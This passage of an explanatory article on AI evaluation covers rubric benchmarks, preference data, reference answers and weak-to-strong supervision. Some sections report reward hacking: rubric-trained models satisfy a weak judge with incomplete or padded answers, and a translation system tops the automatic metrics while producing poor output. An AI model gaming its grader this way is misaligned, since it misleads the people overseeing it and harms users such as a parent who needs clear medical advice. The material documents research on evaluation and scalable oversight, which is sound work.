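The position paper *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) checked the benchmark's 1,135 criteria against medical guidelines, using a language model and manual verification. Guidelines supported 881 (89%) of the 985 clinical criteria. Of the rest, the relevant guideline didn't cover 67, contradicted 28 and described the evidence as lacking for nine. An expert may have good reason to depart from a guideline, but the 28 contradicted criteria are worth rechecking.

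*InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects medical benchmarks, has already dropped the original HealthBench because it no longer separated models well enough, but kept HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench Professional, the project's ten highest-ranked models had a median score of 69.1 for communicating with patients, but their scores for safety and ethics ranged from 21.0 to 62.5, and an overall score hides such differences.

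### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers can also use a judge's rubric score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which lets them train on prompts without an answer key. An ordinary answer key is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion.

Writing a rubric for every training prompt is expensive, so Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model derive them from reference answers. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, labelled "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall". The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

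| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with the reference | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without the reference | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, derived from the reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The judge in the last three rows read the rubric and gave one overall rating. Reference answers were evidently far more useful for deriving criteria than as texts to imitate, and rubrics derived from them did about as well as human-written ones. In a separate comparison, a single generic rubric did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

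HealthBench scores by rubric, so the test favours rubric training. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so the trained model could have scored higher by learning what that grader accepts.

When no reference exists, *Compute as Teacher* (2025) has a model write a stand-in and derives the criteria from it, so the criteria can be no better than the stand-in. Rubrics can also supplement answer keys. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which training with rewards from both rubrics and answer keys beat training with either alone.

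### Scoring well without answering well

The message "I hope you two have a wonderful day! Dinner when you're back?" gets three points for affection, one for the invitation and one for its length. It earns half marks even though it never tells the sister that the sender isn't coming.

A weak judge might also award the other five points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and rechecked its verdicts with three stronger judges. Among the criteria for medical prompts that the training judge newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

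The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement, as if thanking the sister were enough for "thanks her and declines". In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as stated, as if an offer of dinner implied a refusal. In the other 29.4%, it accepted related content, such as a remark about how hard weddings are to plan around, in place of the specific point.

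A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Even when training used the stronger judge, evaluation judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much damage training on rubrics can do. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

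The researchers blame scoring by adding up points, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed essential one. To test this, they edited the original model's answers. Naming one more specific item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Length wasn't the main cause, since cutting the answers by 42% barely helped.

To fix this, they grouped related criteria and gave credit only when a response met the whole group. If the refusal and the affection form one group worth eight points, the evasive message to the sister drops from five points to two, and the alternative message keeps its nine. They also gave each group a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained this way scored 35.0 on the conversation-specific criteria and 36.8 on the consensus criteria. Both scores are better than those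 from ordinary rubric training, but the consensus score is still far below the original model's 54.1.

These results come from small models, and a language model graded the answers. The harm also varied by subject. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the original model in medicine but almost always preferred the rubric-trained model in writing.

Other remedies change what the model can learn to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, and measures gaming by the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another developer. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training. The developer could repair the wedding rubric simply by giving no points to a message without a refusal.

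### Pairwise preferences

Instead of listing criteria, a developer can show annotators two responses and ask which is better. This suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tact. A common way to turn the choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score s such that

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

A reward model, usually a language model adapted for the purpose, then learns to predict these scores for new responses.

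If 60% of annotators prefer the dinner message to the alternative, the gap between their scores is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Fine-tuning on gold responses teaches a model to offer dinner as often as the writers did. Unless the developer also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, training for the highest preference score pushes it towards offering dinner every time, which would leave the 40% who preferred the other message with no influence on the result.

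One score per response can't represent every pattern of preferences either. Suppose three annotators rank a short message, a warm one and one with a dinner invitation. From best to worst, the first annotator ranks them short, warm, dinner; the second warm, dinner, short; and the third dinner, short, warm. Short beats warm, warm beats dinner and dinner beats short, each by two votes to one. The best-fitting scores are all equal, which wrongly predicts an even split on every pair.

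A preference also doesn't show whether either response is good, or why one was preferred. Gunjal and colleagues warn that reward models tend to learn superficial features such as length and formatting.

### Infinity-Chat's 25 annotators per example

Most preference datasets have only a few annotators per example, too few to distinguish a nearly even split from a clear preference. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 25 annotators per example. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot. A language model separated these from 8,817 queries with a single valid answer. The queries were short, in English and already filtered for quality, so these proportions may not hold for all chatbot use.

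For 50 of the prompts, annotators rated 15 responses per prompt from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of responses. Twenty-five people judged every item, producing 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. The annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly across all the options.

Jiang and colleagues compared the average ratings with scores from language models, reward models and LLM judges. The correlations were noticeably weaker for responses of similar quality and for those on which annotators disagreed. Part of this weakening is expected, because correlations normally fall when the items being compared differ less in quality. Still, if a reward model scores two equally liked responses very differently, a model trained on those scores will learn to favour one of them for no good reason.

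### Do models all give the same answer?

The study's best-known finding is that models' answers to open-ended prompts are very similar. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each of 100 prompts from each model and measured their similarity with embeddings. In 79% of the response sets, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the responses appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

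Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much this shows. The original study used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and their similarity is only about 0.11. Any two answers to the same prompt will be more similar than that, since they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains even against this baseline.

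They also found one dominant metaphor where the original study had described two. In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Only 13.6% compared it to a weaver, fewer than chose a sculptor (18.4%) or a pickpocket (16.4%). Some responses offered several metaphors. The models' answers do not look varied, but nobody has measured how often people would choose the river, an ancient metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but stopped because they suspected that most came from language models.

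Rewording the prompt helped somewhat, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. When the researchers asked for startling imagery without clichés, or told models to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%.

If a developer used ten random responses from those 750 as references, about eight would be river metaphors, and a program that scored new metaphors against them would tend to mark down original ones. A developer who wants a model to write varied references should explicitly ask it for different ideas and check that they are different.

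### Should one response cover every reasonable view?

Variety across responses doesn't help a user who reads only one. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described an alternative called Overton pluralism, in which a model puts the whole range of reasonable answers into a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.

Suppose the sender first asks, "Is it wrong to miss my sister's wedding?" A pluralist response might explain that some people see attendance as a family duty, others think a reluctant guest does more harm than an absent one, and many say it depends on the reason. A grader could list the reasonable views in advance and score the response by the share it represents fairly.

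The case for covering several views is strongest when people disagree about values. A chatbot that always gives the majority's opinion would repeat it to very many people, and those who disagree would never see their own view put well. Covering several views also leaves the decision to the user.

However, someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and that decision is as contestable as the definition of "toxic". Listing views side by side can also make a fringe opinion look as common as a popular one, or make a settled question, such as what year Nixon took the US off the gold standard, look open.

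Scoring by coverage also has the same problem as long rubrics, since a model can raise its score by adding more views. For example, the parent of a feverish baby needs to know whether to go to hospital, and a survey of opinion could make that advice hard to find.

The method also can't produce the message itself. The sender can't both explain and refuse to explain, so a draft that tried to satisfy everyone would be useless. For requests like this, the chatbot should ask what the sender wants or offer two short drafts with different approaches. Covering the range of views makes much more sense for the question of whether missing the wedding is wrong, provided the response also indicates how common each view is.

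## When models answer better than the people who write the references

Reference answers and rubrics both depend on someone who knows what a good answer looks like, and models now often write better answers than that person would. Suppose a German clinic has a sign saying "Sonntags geschlossen", which means it is closed every Sunday. A hurried translator writes "Closed this Sunday", and that becomes the reference. A program that scores answers by their similarity to the reference then gives full marks to a model that makes the same mistake, and takes marks off one that correctly writes "Closed on Sundays".

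Such slips mattered little when most machine translations were poor, because an output closer to a professional's version was usually better. Once a model translates better than the professional, moving closer to the reference can raise its score while making its output worse. Högberg and colleagues call it a conundrum that developers use human-made ground truth to build systems meant to surpass people.

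### Translations that beat the reference

The first well-documented case comes from machine translation. At WMT, a yearly conference, teams translate the same new texts and annotators mark the errors in each translation. The annotators also mark errors in the human reference in the same way.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, compared these results over three years. A human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. The English–Spanish reference ranked eighth of 15, and the two English–German references ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

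Annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. The Spanish reference had the lowest rate, 19%, but ranked eighth, while the 2022 English–Chinese reference ranked first with errors in 86% of its segments. This suggests that references lost their lead mainly because the systems improved.

The 2025 evaluation covered more languages, and its results were more mixed. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten. The table shows some of the average scores, out of 100.

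| Translation from English into | Human | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

A model can beat the reference without beating good human translation. For Maasai, the annotators considered both translations nearly useless. WMT's translators are professionals, but their work doesn't go through the editing that a published novel or a sworn legal translation would. One annotator judged all the Czech translations, so that result could reflect personal taste.

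Marking errors also gives no credit for especially good writing. A researcher who rechecked 40 Serbian documents therefore marked passages that departed from the source's wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. Gemini still came out ahead overall because it made fewer errors.

Shy-hunyuan-MT would have won on automatic scores. It ranked first on them in nearly every language, probably because its developers had used similar scores as training rewards. These included Egyptian Arabic, where human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that automatic measures can easily miss.

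### Replacing the human reference

For its 2026 task, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to edit machine output instead of starting from scratch, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to replace the missing references. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and programs that score a translation without a reference helped choose the best version of each.

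A language-identification program flagged 154 documents in the first selection as being in the wrong language, nine of them incorrectly. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, almost always Russian. The scoring programs had given fluent Russian higher scores than correct Kazakh. A penalty for the wrong language removed the problem, which was found only because someone checked for it.

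Human annotators later rated the chosen translations level with those of the strongest competing systems where the selection had kept a leading model's version, and up to 17 points lower where it hadn't. A developer who used the weaker translations as references would have marked down better ones for differing from them.

Alternatively, a strong language model can judge each translation against the source text alone. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent, reproduces results from WMT's 2026 test of such judges. The top official entry, Gemini 3.6 Flash working without references, had an average correlation of 0.830 with human judgements. The character-overlap measure chrF, which needs a reference, reached 0.746. An older program that also works without a reference scored only 0.575, so dropping the reference wasn't enough by itself. The judge has to know both languages well, and the human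 judgements used to test it have to be sound.

### GDPval

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies a similar comparison to office work. It compares the model's answer with a human's, and the model's answer can be judged better even if it doesn't resemble the human one.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Recruits needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request based on the professional's own work, often with files to consult, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides. The deliverables took the professionals seven hours on average, and some took weeks. Other experts reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks at least three times.

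OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 tasks, which it calls the gold subset. To score a model on these tasks, an expert in the same occupation looks at the request and files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. The researchers collected three deliverables per task from each model and had three experts grade each one, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

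The blinding was imperfect. Claude's answers were often in the first person, those from OpenAI's models had many dashes, and Grok's sometimes included its name. An expert who recognised a model's style could have favoured or penalised that model.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of seven models. Experts judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude did particularly well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Experts giving an overall preference can therefore choose the better-looking document over the more accurate one.

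Scores rose quickly. In *GDPVAL*, Arora (2025) discusses a "win rate" of 70.9% reported by that December, and in updated results the top model scored about 74%, counting ties. Whether a score includes ties matters, and Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard shows both versions. If 10% of comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, a model exactly as good as the professionals scores 45% if only wins count and 55% if ties count too.

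By late 2026, a prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, compared models with each other using Elo ratings, which work like the Bradley–Terry scores described earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857. By the usual Elo formula, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the two is uncertain.

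Patwardhan and colleagues had anticipated such a change and suggested that stronger models could replace the human baseline so that scores never reach a ceiling. This keeps the test useful for comparing models, but an Elo rating of 1866 doesn't show how often a professional would have done better.

A high score also doesn't mean a model can do the whole job. GDPval gives the model complete instructions and one attempt, whereas professionals often have to find out what the client wants. It also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to people or on unwritten knowledge of the workplace. Like any preference test, it relies on graders being able to recognise better work.

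### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can sometimes settle which answer was better. Forecasting benchmarks such as ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can leak the answers or write a mistaken reference. A model that forecasts better than every human expert can outscore them all.

A common choice for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, here the squared difference between the forecast and an outcome of 1 or 0. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

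One outcome says little about a forecaster, because an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. Suppose the true chance is 80% on every question, and one model always says 80% while another always says 70%. The better model's average score will be 0.16 and the other's 0.17. On a single question, though, the gap between them varies with a standard deviation of 0.08. For the expected difference to be twice its standard error, the test needs

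(2 × 0.08 ÷ 0.01)² = 256

independent questions. Questions about the same election or the same market aren't independent, so a real test may need many more.

Outcomes also need careful definitions. If the question is whether the clinic will open on Sundays by June, someone has to decide whether a single Sunday counts. Testing a model on past events avoids the wait for results, but its training data may already include them.

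The larger limitation is that the sender can see how the sister reacts to one message about the wedding, but not how she would have reacted to the other. The bank had the same problem with its rejected loan applicants. A developer could assign two styles of message at random to many senders and record what follows. That would show which style works better on average, if the developer can define "better", since an apology that prevents an argument may also mislead the sister about why the sender stayed away.

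### Hiding the answers from a weak supervisor

Some questions have no outcome that would settle them, and others take decades to resolve. Researchers can still study the problem by simulating it with questions whose answers they know. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of human supervisors and a large one in place of a future system more capable than its supervisors. They hoped the large model would outperform the small one that supervised it, and called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

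*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual procedure:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new items, and fine-tune a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

The main result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

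PGR = (trained − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy, "trained" is the accuracy of the large model that learned from it, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, then

PGR = (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75

so the large model recovered three-quarters of what it lost by having a poor teacher. If it had copied the supervisor's mistakes exactly, it would have scored 60% and the PGR would be 0. It can do better because it already knows a great deal from earlier training, and the weak labels may be enough to show it what the task is.

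Burns and colleagues found that large models usually beat their supervisors. The PGR reached about 0.8 on some language tasks when the large model had an added incentive to trust its own confident answers. Ordinary training, without this incentive, reached only about 0.1 on predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to how developers train models on open-ended prompts.

Calculating the PGR requires ground truth, because researchers use correct answers to work out all three accuracies and to train both the supervisor and the ceiling model. On questions that nobody can answer, they couldn't calculate it or tell whether the method had worked, so they have to assume that success on known questions carries over. That assumption may not hold, because the large model has probably read many human explanations of the known tasks, and none exist for tasks beyond human ability.

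A follow-up paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), found that the method can fail when the supervisor labels images unlike those it had learned on. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the large model ended up less accurate than its supervisor, which makes the PGR negative. This is worrying because people supervising a more capable system would also be judging unfamiliar material.

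The gap in ability between supervisor and student may matter too. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models were close in size. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from a supervisor of the same size than from one with 1.5 billion. But bigger students also made better use of weak supervision, which could offset some of the disadvantage of a wider gap.

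Developers still need correct answers to know when to stop training a student on weak labels, because too much training can make it worse. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports a small controlled experiment in which a student trained on 75 weakly labelled examples fitted them perfectly but did about as well as its supervisor on new ones. With 2,000 examples, it did better than the supervisor. With 20,000, it improved early and then got worse as training continued. The researchers could see the decline because they had the true labels.

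### Is checking easier than producing?

A common reply is that supervisors only need to recognise good answers, not produce them. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 2,021 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 43 × 47 is right. Lean is the most extreme example, since a small program can check a proof that no person could have found. GDPval's figures also support the reply, because experts needed about seven hours to produce a deliverable and just over one hour to compare it with others.

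But the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that each pair had a better deliverable and that graders erred independently, each grader was right with a probability p for which

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

which gives about 82%. That is good enough to rank models over 1,980 comparisons, but not to rely on one expert's verdict about one document.

The advantage shrinks further when all the answers are good. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored 651 translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of nearly 16 points. When translations were compared in pairs, the average annotator agreed with a panel of experts on the better one only 54.7% of the time. Tencent's language-model judge agreed with the panel 59.9% of the time.

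Checking an answer can also be nearly as hard as producing one. A reviewer may have to repeat the search to find out whether a report left out an important lawsuit. Several experts can miss a subtle error in a long argument, as the FrontierMath audit showed. Other flaws can't be seen in the work itself. Two bridge designs may look equally sound until one has carried traffic for 20 years.

Models can help by flagging possible mistakes for a person to confirm. This works well when a mistake is easy to recognise once it is pointed out, such as a wrong sign or an invented court case. It works less well when confirming the mistake requires the same expertise as avoiding it, because a false criticism can be as convincing as a true one.

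Developers can test their checkers by hiding known errors in otherwise good work and counting how many they catch. If the checkers miss 30 of 100 planted errors, their approval isn't enough to show that work is correct. Catching all 100 is weaker evidence that their approval can be trusted, because somebody already knew how to recognise the planted errors.
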